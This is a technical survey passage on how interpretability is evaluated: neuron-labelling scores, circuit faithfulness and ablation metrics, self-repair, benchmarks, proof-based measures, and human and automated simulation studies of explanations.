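Researchers have to examine a network's neurons and circuits to find out what it does with its input, which heatmaps do not show. The metric-based account has scores for both neurons and circuits. A neuron scores well if it responds to something people have a word for. A circuit scores well if it reproduces a behaviour with the rest of the network ablated.

### Network Dissection

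Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, scored the neurons of image networks against photographs in which people had marked more than a thousand concepts, from colours and textures to lamps and kitchens. Most of the labels apply to individual pixels. A neuron in such a network computes an activation at every position in the image, which gives a coarse map. For one neuron and one concept, the procedure is:

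1. Run the network on every image and collect the neuron's activations.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of those activations exceed.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the labelled image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Compare this active region with the pixels that carry the concept's label, over the whole dataset:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in at least one of them)

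Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector for a concept if its intersection over union (IoU) with that concept is above 0.04. If several concepts qualify, the neuron is labeled with the highest-scoring one. A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for.

The IoU cut-off of 0.04 is lenient. Suppose a neuron's active region covers 1,000 pixels in total and lamps cover 3,000. If 154 pixels are in both, the two regions together cover 3,846 pixels, and the IoU is 154 / 3,846 = 0.04. The neuron then counts as a lamp detector, although about 85% of its active region lies on other things. Bau and colleagues report that moving the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks compare. This supports using the score to compare networks, but it doesn't support trusting the label of any one neuron.

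The score also depends on how common a concept is. If a neuron's active region covers 0.5% of the pixels and sky covers 20%, the IoU cannot exceed 0.5 / 20 = 0.025, even if the neuron responds only to sky.

Bau and colleagues checked the labels by showing people the image patches that activated a neuron most and asking whether a phrase described most of them. They checked only neurons that people had already found interpretable. In the last of the five layers they tested, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because the dataset had too few words for simple colours and textures, and the method cannot score a neuron for a concept the dataset lacks. For one neuron, the method chose "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Both phrases may describe the same patches, so raters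 cannot settle which is right, just as the training sentences could not separate "doctor" from "male".

The paper's most informative experiment tests whether single neurons are worth labelling at all. Earlier work had found them no more interpretable than random mixtures of neurons. Bau and colleagues took a layer of 256 neurons from a network trained to recognise places and applied a random rotation, which turns the 256 activations into 256 mixtures without losing any information. With only two neurons, *a* for lamps and *b* for wheels, one such mixture is (a + b)/√2, which responds to both. After the rotation, the layer had detectors for 80% fewer concepts, and smaller rotations reduced the number less. So concepts line up with this network's neurons more than with arbitrary directions. The longer *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) repeats this conclusion.

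The rotation need not change the network's outputs, because the next layer can undo it before doing its usual calculation. Two networks can therefore give identical outputs on every image and get very different scores. Bau and colleagues conclude that interpretability is distinct from the ability to classify and must be measured separately. But anyone who knew the rotation could reverse it and find the lamp neuron again, so a low score may mean only that the researcher measured along the wrong directions. This matters in practice because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated concepts. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review by Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), concludes that networks do not naturally divide into neurons.

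A high score shows that the neuron is active where lamps are, but later layers might not use it. Newer scores, which rate a written description by how well it predicts a neuron's activations, have the same limitation. An experimenter has to intervene on a component to find out whether the network uses it.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) developed three scores for circuits while studying indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, an early language model. In this task, the model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

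A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, then converts the logits to probabilities. Wang and colleagues subtracted the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one and averaged the difference over many sentences. The average was 3.56 for the full model.

Their circuit consists of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. In their account, some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others turn attention away from "John", and a last group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output. They tested the circuit by replacing every head outside it with its average activation on sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. These averages keep the grammar but lose the information about which name occurs twice.

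Write M for the full model, C for the circuit, and F for the average logit difference when only the named parts work normally. The first score, faithfulness, is the gap

|F(M) − F(C)|,

which should be small. It was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the full model's performance. This does not mean that 26 heads can do the task alone. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left the rest of the model running, including its MLP layers, which process each position separately. When they ablated all the MLP layers after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

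Faithfulness can also miss half of a mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes, A and B, and either is enough for a score of 4. A researcher who finds only A has a perfectly faithful circuit, since F(M) = F(A) = 4. The completeness test removes the same set of components K from the circuit and from the model and compares the results:

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)| should be small for every K in C.

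If K is all of A, the circuit scores 0 but the model still scores 4, which shows that the circuit is missing something.

Minimality checks for the opposite error, components that do not belong. For each component v, there should be some set K for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)| is large.

The set K is needed for cases like the two routes. In a circuit that contains both A and B, removing one component of A doesn't change the score, because B still works. If B has already been removed, removing that component lowers the score from 4 to 0.

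Nobody can check completeness for every K, since 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets and whole groups of heads, and found only small gaps. Then they built sets one component at a time, always choosing the addition that widened the gap, and reached a gap of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. They acknowledge that their circuit failed this hardest version of the test. It did better on minimality, where every component changed the score by at least a small amount, 1% of the original.

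They also scored a simpler circuit that left out several groups of heads. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit. Someone choosing by faithfulness alone would have picked the simpler circuit, even though random removals readily showed it was incomplete.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues propose ratios that apply to any set of components S and any behaviour with a numerical score:

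Necessity = 1 − (score with S ablated) / (score of the full model)

Sufficiency = (score with everything except S ablated) / (score of the full model)

Suppose a model scores 4.0 on a behaviour when intact, 1.0 with the circuit ablated, and 3.2 with only the circuit kept. The circuit's necessity is 1 − 1.0/4.0 = 0.75, and its sufficiency is 3.2/4.0 = 0.80.

These ratios make sense only if a score of zero means the behaviour is gone. That is true of a logit difference, where zero means no preference between two names, but not of accuracy on yes-or-no questions. If ablation lowers accuracy from 90% to 50%, the network is guessing, but necessity is only 1 − 50/90 = 0.44.

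The third ratio measures how specific the circuit is to this behaviour. The effect of ablating S is the full model's score minus its score with S ablated.

Specificity = |effect on the target behaviour| / (sum of |effects| on the target and the control behaviours)

In the example, the effect on the target is 3.0. If ablating the circuit also reduces performance by 0.5 on each of two control behaviours, specificity is 3.0/4.0 = 0.75. Adding a third control on which performance falls by 2.0 would lower specificity to 3.0/6.0 = 0.50. With no controls, specificity is always 1, so the number means little unless the researcher lists the controls and justifies them.

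Barez and colleagues recommend comparing a circuit's necessity and sufficiency with those of random sets of components of the same size, because damaging any large part of a network may ruin its performance. If ablating random sets of that size also left a score of 1.0, a necessity of 0.75 would not distinguish this circuit from a random set. Barez and colleagues also note that circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour.

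If a circuit beats the random sets by a wide margin, that is good evidence that its components produce most of the behaviour on the inputs tested. But the scores do not test the researcher's account of what each component does, because that account is not part of any of the formulas. If Wang and colleagues had mixed up the roles of the heads that detect the repeated name and the heads that copy the other one, every score would have been the same. They needed separate experiments to test those roles. For example, they calculated what each name mover would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

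The scores may not carry over to other inputs either. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tests GPT-2 circuits on variants of the same task. One automatic method, limited to 5% of the model's connections, found a circuit on two-person sentences. Its faithfulness was 0.07 on those sentences and −0.62 on a three-person variant. A circuit found on a variant with filler scored 0.33 on the two-person sentences, higher than the circuit found on those sentences. Scores this low suggest that the method works badly at that size, so they are weak evidence about better circuits. They still show how much a result can depend on which sentences a researcher uses.

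### Scores that depend on the ablation

In the worked example, necessity was 0.75 because ablation left a score of 1.0. If the experimenter had used a different reference value, such as an average activation instead of zero, and ablation had left 2.0, necessity would have been 1 − 2.0/4.0 = 0.50 for the same circuit.

Scores for real circuits are sensitive to the ablation method. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method. They then retested the circuit from Wang and colleagues, measuring the percentage of the full model's logit difference that it recovered. Wang and colleagues had reported 87%.

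| Change to the test | Effect on the percentage recovered |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections between components instead of whole components | much higher, with a median well over 100% in one version |
| Use activations from another sentence instead of an average | lower |
| Ablate at every word position instead of only the positions the circuit leaves out | lower |
| Average over a larger set of sentences | higher |
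| Take a percentage for each sentence, then average the percentages | much higher |

The first result is awkward because Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections at particular positions, and the version with a median over 100% best matches that description.

The last row is pure arithmetic. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two sentences, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit recovers 100%. But the recoveries for the individual sentences are 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%. An overall figure near 100% can hide large errors that cancel out. Miller and colleagues found large differences between sentences in the real circuit, including a few with recoveries in the tens of thousands of percent. They recommend reporting the worst cases as well as the average. Barez and colleagues mention a 2026 proposal for a recovery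 score that stays between 0 and 1. This would rule out such extreme values, but the score would still depend on how the experimenter ablates.

Some of these choices have a right answer. If the claim is about connections, the experimenter should ablate connections. For others, Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation partly determines what the task is. In the sentence about Mary and John, the model has to produce a name and choose the right one. Replacing activations with zero destroys the information that a name should come next, so a circuit has to supply that information to pass. Replacing them with averages from similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to supply the choice between names. The necessity scores of 0.75 and 0.50 could therefore both be correct but measure different tasks, and a reader who sees only the score cannot tell which task it measures.

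Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that switching between logits and probabilities as the metric can change which components rank as most important. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about one mechanism. A third study found both partly right, but their results could not be compared because their methods differed.

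### Self-repair

Necessity scores can also be too low because the rest of the network compensates for the ablated part. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named "backup name movers", started copying the name. Researchers call this self-repair. Wang and colleagues guessed that it came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

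In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter language model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be the whole explanation. They ablated one layer at a time while the model completed 1,209 factual statements, and measured how much each later layer added to the logit of the model's answer. When they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the leading answer's logit, lowered it less. These changes made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit in the middle of the network, where the effect was strongest.

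In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair in single heads by comparing a head's direct effect, meaning what it adds straight to the logit of the correct word, with the drop in that logit after ablation. If a head adds 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the network have made up 0.3. They found self-repair on ordinary text in models of several families and sizes, but it was erratic. For the same head, the network might make up almost nothing on one word and more than the whole loss on another, in which case ablating the head improved the prediction.

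Part of the effect arises because the model divides its final activations by a measure of their overall size before computing logits. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a logit of 5. Removing the head should lower the logit to 4, but if it also makes the activations 10% smaller overall, the model divides by 0.9 of the previous amount and the logit becomes 4 / 0.9 = 4.44. The logit falls by 0.56 instead of 1, although no other component has changed what it does. As a rough guide only, Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average.

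Suppose the circuit in the worked example contributes 3.0 of the full model's 4.0. Without self-repair, ablating it leaves 1.0, so necessity is 0.75. If other components restore 1.0, ablation leaves 2.0 and necessity is 0.50. Changing the reference value also gave 0.50, so we can't identify the cause from the score alone.

The right figure depends on what the person wants to know. The lower one suits someone who plans to delete a circuit to remove a dangerous behaviour, because the network will still have half the behaviour afterwards. It would mislead someone who wants to know how the intact network produces the behaviour, and might lead them to dismiss a component that produces most of it. Rushing and Nanda think the damage to circuit research is limited, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and still stand out after partial repair. Researchers may still wrongly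 include or leave out borderline components.

### Networks with known circuits

Researchers can test whether these scores pick the right components by using a network whose circuit is already known. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer, the type of network that most language models use. Since the program is known, it should be possible to check the scores against it.

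One such program reports, at each position in a text, the proportion of characters so far that are "x". Conmy and colleagues used it in 2023 to test three automatic methods for finding circuits, and all three missed part of the known circuit. Miller and colleagues traced the failure to one connection, which carries the position of each character to an attention head. The program needs this information, but activation patching replaces it with the positions from another text, which are identical, so the connection seems to do nothing. Setting the connection to zero removes the positions and breaks the program.

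The answer key assumed that removed parts were set to zero, while the three methods used patching or approximations to it. When Miller and colleagues changed the key to match the methods, and adapted two of them to score connections instead of components, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. So even an experimenter who has the program that produced the weights must specify what counts as removing a part before the circuit is fully defined.

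Compiled networks are also unlike trained ones. InterpBench, which Gupta and colleagues released in 2024, is a collection of small transformers trained to implement circuits chosen in advance. Training swaps activations between inputs and adjusts the weights until the output changes as it would if the model were using the chosen circuit. It also adjusts the weights so that components outside the circuit don't affect the output. The resulting weights are more realistic than compiled ones, and the correct circuit is still known. But this training also removes the backup components that make circuits in ordinary models hard to find, so success on InterpBench may overstate how well a method will work on those models.

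The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB; Mueller et al., 2025) mostly uses ordinary language models, on tasks that include indirect object identification, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. One part ranks methods for finding circuits, and the other ranks methods for finding where a model stores a particular quantity, such as the digit to carry in a sum. The correct circuit is unknown for most of these models, so the circuit ranking relies on faithfulness, measured at many circuit sizes. The ranking therefore also depends on how the experimenter ablates.

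Two families of method did best at finding circuits. One learns by optimisation which parts of the network it can switch off. Barez and colleagues say that such methods usually find smaller circuits, but that the results vary with random chance and training settings. The other family estimates the effect of patching every connection at once:

estimated effect = (gradient of the score with respect to the connection) × (difference between its values on the two inputs)

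This takes three passes through the network in total, whereas patching each connection separately would take one pass per connection. But it assumes that the score changes in a straight line between the two values, which was also the weakness of using gradients as attributions. In the other half of the benchmark, a method trained on labelled examples of the quantity did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons.

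### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Every circuit score discussed so far is an average over some inputs and depends on a choice of ablation. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) proposes a measure that avoids both. If people understand a network, they should be able to prove that it performs well without trying every input, and the better they understand it, the shorter the proof should be.

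They worked with tiny transformers trained to output the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. One valid proof is to run the network on all of them and count the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of how the network works. Suppose a researcher has found that the network works by paying more attention to larger numbers. In a simplified version of the proof this allows, a computer checks this for each pair of numbers, which takes 64² = 4,096 comparisons, and a general argument extends the result to lists of four.

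The shorter proof usually gives a weaker guarantee, for example that the network is right on at least 90% of inputs when the true figure is 99%. This is because the proof has to assume that the parts of the network the explanation does not cover reduce accuracy as much as they possibly could. If the explanation is wrong, the checks fail or the guarantee becomes useless. Proof length is therefore meaningful only together with the guarantee, since a one-line proof can show that any network is right at least 0% of the time.

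Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on networks trained from 151 random starting points. Shorter proofs seemed to need more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. They found that the main obstacle to scaling to larger networks is the accumulation of small unexplained errors. Suppose 100 leftover terms could each shift a logit by up to 0.05 in either direction. If their signs are random, they will mostly cancel and shift it by around 0.5. A proof that doesn't establish the signs must allow for a shift of 100 × 0.05 = 5, which is enough to overturn a correct answer that leads by 4.

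A proof also needs an exact statement of what the network should do. That is easy to write when the task is finding the largest number in a list. Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people need interpretability because no such statement exists for complex systems.

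## Testing whether people can predict what the network will do

People can test whether they can predict a network's behavior even without an exact statement of what it should do. In its simplest form, the user-study account holds that an explanation is good if it makes people better at predicting the network. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues defend the idea behind this account in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), arguing that nobody can observe interpretability directly. Researchers can only vary things that might affect it, such as how many inputs a model uses or whether people can see its formula, and then measure what people can do. On this view, a model is interpretable if users behave as though they understand it, whatever its designer thinks.

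The benefit of an explanation is then its utility:

utility = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people correctly predict 60% of a network's outputs without an explanation and 70% with one, the explanation's utility is 10 percentage points. The subtraction is needed because people can often predict many outputs without an explanation. For example, if a network classifies film reviews as positive or negative and is right 81% of the time, anyone who classifies the reviews correctly will predict 81% of its outputs without knowing anything about how it works.

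### Forward and counterfactual simulation

Doshi-Velez and Kim's forward and counterfactual simulation are tests of this kind. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, changed both.

In forward simulation, people see an explanation of the same input they are asked about, so the explanation can reveal the answer. LIME, one of the methods Hase and Bansal studied, approximates the network near a single input with a weighted sum of a few features. Its explanation includes the output this sum predicts, which is usually the network's output too, so a participant could copy the answer without understanding the network. Hase and Bansal therefore explained some examples and tested people on others.

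In their counterfactual test, the participant sees an input, the network's output and an explanation of that output, then predicts the output for an edited version of the input. This is easier to run on a large scale than Doshi-Velez and Kim's earlier proposal, which asked people to invent their own edits. It also reduces leakage, because the explanation is about the original input rather than the edited one the participant is asked about.

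### Designing a fair test

Hase and Bansal's forward test has four steps:

1. The participant studies 16 examples with the network's predictions but no explanations.
2. The participant predicts the network's output for 16 or 32 new inputs.
3. The participant studies the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations.
4. The participant predicts the outputs for the inputs from step 2 again.

The utility is the change in accuracy between steps 2 and 4. Hase and Bansal chose test inputs so that the network was right on half and wrong on the other half, to stop people from succeeding by guessing the true label. Someone who labelled every film review correctly but ignored the network would then score 50%. They also made people answer every question. If people could skip questions, a rule that covered 10 inputs out of 100 and predicted 9 of them correctly would seem 90% accurate, although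 it was no help with the other 90 inputs.

Comparing people with themselves removes differences between individuals. Hase and Bansal attribute any gain to the explanations, but some of it could come from practice, because by step 4 participants have seen the examples twice and are answering the same questions for the second time. A control group that studied the examples twice without explanations would show how much.

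The choice of participants also affects the result. Hase and Bansal recruited students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics, because some of the explanations used probabilities. Other researchers recruit members of the public online, which is cheaper, but the results may not apply to the engineers or doctors who will use the system. Sokol and Vogt (2024), in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?*, report that realistic studies with domain experts can give very different results from simplified ones. They think the main reasons findings conflict include neglect of context and small differences in how researchers run the studies.

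Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data, guards against selective reporting. A team that tries five kinds of explanation on two datasets with two tests has 20 results to choose from. If none of the explanations works, about one of the 20 results will still pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance by chance.

Researchers also have to decide how many people they need. Suppose they expect an explanation to raise accuracy from 60% to 70%. They want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real, and a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none. If each person answers one question, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

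n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Here

n = 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 353,

or about 700 people in total. To detect a rise from 60% to 65%, each group would need nearly 1,470 people, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number.

Asking each person several questions reduces the number of people needed, but not in proportion to the number of questions, because a careful person tends to do well on all of them. If everyone answers 20 questions and answers from the same person have a pairwise correlation of 0.1, the 20 answers carry as much information as 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.1) ≈ 7 answers from different people. The researchers would then need about 51 people per group.

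### Explanations that people liked but did not learn from

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 39 tests in total, taken by about 30 students. The tests covered two networks, one that classified film reviews and one that used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Besides LIME, they tested a method that gives a rule for when the prediction should hold, one that shows a similar known case (a "prototype"), one that edits the input step by step until the prediction changes, and a combination of all four.

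Without explanations, people correctly predicted about 63% of the outputs for reviews and 71% for the income data. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20). Prototypes raised accuracy in the counterfactual tests by 9.5 points (interval about 1 to 18). No other method had a statistically significant effect on either dataset or in either type of test.

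This is weak evidence that the other methods fail, because the study was too small to detect moderate effects. For the combined explanations of reviews, the estimated gain was 3.8 points, but the interval ran from −7 to 15, so the explanations could have been harmful or very useful. The two positive results are also insecure, because they come from 20 overlapping comparisons and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for that number.

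One of the study's examples shows how an explanation can fit a prediction without helping people predict how the network will rate an edited review. The network rated a review of a "bittersweet" film as positive. The edited version replaced "bittersweet" with "teary", "rich" with "vibrant" and "human" with "devoid", and the network rated it negative. According to the rule-based explanation, the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but that rule didn't cover a review without the word. LIME gave all three words tiny weights, so people couldn't tell from it that changing them would matter. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after people had seen explanations.

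Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. The combined explanations were among the highest rated, although they had no clear effect on participants' accuracy. For film reviews, Hase and Bansal estimated that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. This does not rule out a link between ratings and accuracy, as they point out, but it is no reason to replace a prediction test with a questionnaire, which measures how plausible explanations seem.

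### Better prediction without better decisions

A person might learn to predict a model and still not use it well. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested this in four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The models were linear, so the results may not apply to neural networks.

The first experiment randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. One group had no model. The others had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment, with its formula either visible or hidden. The two models gave the same rounded predictions on nearly all the apartments, so these groups differed almost only in what they saw of the model. For each apartment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

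People who could see the two-input formula were best at predicting the model's output, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who had the eight-input model with a hidden formula. On ordinary apartments, people's estimates would have been more accurate on average if they had simply adopted the model's. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a $50,000 difference in how far people departed from the model, so the null result is more informative than it would be in a small study.

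Showing people the formula even did some harm. The models added $350,000 for every bathroom, so they overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see a formula corrected this price less than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave the same results.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much information and distracted them from the unusual apartment. In a later experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the difference between people who saw the formula and people who didn't almost disappeared. When people estimated prices before seeing the model, those shown the formula also corrected the model's mistakes better than in the first two experiments.

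Anyone given the formula for a model with two inputs can calculate what it will predict. But they can do this correctly without knowing whether the prediction is reasonable, for example whether having three bathrooms should add a million dollars to the price of a one-bedroom apartment. A test of whether users notice a network's mistakes therefore has to include cases where the network is wrong.

### Checking a computed score against people

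User studies are expensive, so *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) investigated whether they could be replaced by counting the operations a program carries out to run the model on an input. In the paper's decision tree example, an input takes 17 operations if it reaches its answer at a depth of 5, and 32 at a depth of 10.

They preregistered the predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the count rose. They recruited 1,000 people online and analysed the answers of the 930 who passed an attention check and said they had really tried. Each person worked through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) and a very small neural network by hand. This is simulatability in Lipton's strict sense, with no separate explanation. Each person then had to predict the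 answer for a slightly changed input, without space to redo the calculation.

| Model | Correct on the original input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% | 25% |

After correcting for the number of tests, Slack and colleagues could not distinguish the 54% accuracy on the changed network input from guessing. People could follow the steps of the calculation more often than they could predict how a small change to the input would affect the result.

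As the number of operations rose, people took longer, as predicted, but their accuracy clearly fell only for decision trees. The counts for logistic regressions and networks covered narrower ranges that did not overlap, so we cannot tell from the data whether networks were harder because they needed more operations or for some other reason. The count is therefore a reasonable proxy, in Doshi-Velez and Kim's sense, for the time people need, but it is a reasonable proxy for their accuracy only when the model is a decision tree.

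### Predicting which image activates a neuron

The same kind of test works for a single neuron. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) used it to test feature visualisation on InceptionV1, the image classifier in which Olah and colleagues found curve detectors. Feature visualisation starts with a picture, often random noise, and gradually changes its pixels to raise a neuron's activation. Researchers study the resulting synthetic image to find out what the neuron responds to.

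Participants saw up to nine such images, then chose which of two new photographs also activated the neuron strongly. One photograph came from the top of the neuron's range and the other from the bottom. People were right 82% of the time with the feature visualisations, compared with about 50% with no reference images. When they instead saw the real photographs that activated the neuron most, a simpler kind of explanation, they were right 92% of the time.

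The main experiment had only 10 participants, but a second one with 23 gave the same result. Experts and lay people did not differ significantly in the second experiment, though a moderate difference could easily be missed with so few participants.

A defender of synthetic images could reply that they are meant to show what causes a neuron to activate. Dogs' eyes nearly always appear in photographs with dogs' faces, so photographs may not reveal which of the two a neuron responds to. A synthetic image might isolate the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They made two versions of a photograph, each with a square covering a different place, and asked people which version activated the neuron more.

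Without reference images, people were right 60% of the time, perhaps because they could guess that covering the main object would matter more. Synthetic images raised this to about 68%, which is 18 points above chance, but their utility was only the gain of about 8 points. Real photographs and other reference images gave 66% or 67%. The study, which had 323 online participants, found no significant advantage for synthetic images on the task that should have suited them best.

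In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) extended the original task to 767 units in nine networks. Most of these units were groups of neurons that detect the same thing at different positions. They collected more than 130,000 responses, about 76,000 of which passed all quality checks. With real photographs as references, people scored around 80% on every network. Larger networks and networks trained on more images were no easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (InceptionV1).

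These scores depend heavily on which photographs people choose between. In the usual task, both come from the extreme ends of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme photographs, at the 99th percentile, accuracy fell sharply. With synthetic references, it fell almost to chance. The units people predicted best in the easy version were not reliably the ones they predicted best in the harder one.

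Most inputs in normal use produce activations far from either extreme. A person who can recognise the few images that activate a neuron most may therefore be unable to say what the neuron does the rest of the time. How much a high score on such a test means depends on how the researchers chose the test images.

### Replacing the participants with a program

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take over 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. Testing larger networks would cost far more, so researchers have tried to build programs that predict how well people would do.

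In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used a program that measures how similar two images look. The program chose whichever test photograph looked more like one of the reference photographs. Its choices matched people's reasonably well only in the early layers of a network, and even there agreement was at most 0.71 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

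A later version works much better. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, published in 2024, used a similarity measure that its makers had adjusted to match human judgements. Let E⁺ be the reference images that activate a unit most and E⁻ those that activate it least. Let q⁺ be the test photograph that activates it strongly and q⁻ the other one. Write s(q, E) for the average similarity between q and the images in E. The program's estimated chance of choosing correctly is

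p = σ(α × {[s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻)] − [s(q⁻, E⁺) − s(q⁻, E⁻)]})

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and α controls how quickly the estimate moves away from 0.5. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of photographs.

Suppose, using invented figures, that q⁺ has a similarity of 0.60 to the strongly activating images and 0.30 to the weakly activating ones, while q⁻ has similarities of 0.35 and 0.45. The expression in curly brackets is then 0.30 − (−0.10) = 0.40. If α is 10, p = σ(4) ≈ 0.98, so the program predicts that the task will be easy.

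The scores correlated at 0.80 with people's accuracy on the same units. Because only about 30 people had judged each unit, random variation would have limited even a perfect predictor to about 0.82. Zimmermann and colleagues then used the program to pick the 42 units in each of two networks that should be easiest for people and the 42 that should be hardest. No one had yet been tested on these units. A new group of 236 participants did best on the units with high scores and worst on those with low scores, as predicted. This is stronger evidence than the original correlation because the program's predictions could have been wrong.

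The program can predict how well people will do just by comparing pictures, with no access to the network. Participants may therefore have done the task by matching pictures too, without forming any idea of what the unit responds to. The program also has the same weakness as the easy task, because its test photographs come from the extremes.

Zimmermann and colleagues used the program instead of human participants to score more than 70 million units in 835 networks, a scale that would have been impossible in a human study. Networks that classified images more accurately tended to have lower scores. This finding depends on the program remaining accurate for hundreds of networks on which nobody has compared it with people.

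### Language models that describe and simulate neurons

For language models, the explanation of a neuron is usually a sentence. In 2023, Bills and colleagues automated both the writing and the testing of such sentences. One language model describes what a neuron in another model responds to. A language model then serves as the participant, using the description to predict the neuron's activation at each word of a text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

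Suppose the description is "names of countries". For the words "Canada", "maple", "France" and "wine", the simulator guesses activations of 10, 0, 10 and 0, while the real activations are 8, 0, 6 and 2. The correlation is 0.95. It would be the same if the guesses were 1, 0, 1 and 0, because correlation doesn't depend on the overall scale, only on how closely the guesses rise and fall with the activations.

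A wrong description can still get a high correlation. If Canada is the only country in the test texts, "names of countries" and "Canada" get the same score, just as "doctor" and "male" did on the training sentences. In 2023, Huang and colleagues questioned whether the descriptions in this kind of work are correct.

The score also depends on the simulator. A good description can get a low score if the simulator is weak. A strong simulator may succeed with a description that people would find useless, such as a list of 200 rare words, because it can check each word against the list, which would tire a person.

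Researchers have continued to automate this work. Barez and colleagues treat automated interpretability as one of the field's six research orientations in their 2026 survey. They also propose guardrails for it and discuss how to combine it with human analysis, which suggests that they do not think the automated results are sufficient on their own.

### When a stand-in becomes a metric

A program's score can still fit the user-study account if it estimates how well people would do and has been checked against their actual performance. The check must cover the kind of explanation, task and reader that the score is meant for. The scores from Zimmermann and colleagues' program meet this condition for online participants choosing between extreme photographs. They have not been shown to estimate how well an engineer would predict a unit's ordinary activations. Sokol and Vogt doubt that language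 models can replace participants in general, because each setting in which people use explanations is too specific.

The check may also no longer apply once developers train networks to score well. Zimmermann and colleagues hope developers will do this to make networks more interpretable, but they validated their score on networks that had not been trained for it. Such training might produce units whose top images the program rates as similar but which people find no easier to predict, much as Hsia and colleagues raised explanation scores without improving the explanations. Developers would then need to test people on the new networks before claiming that they were more interpretable.

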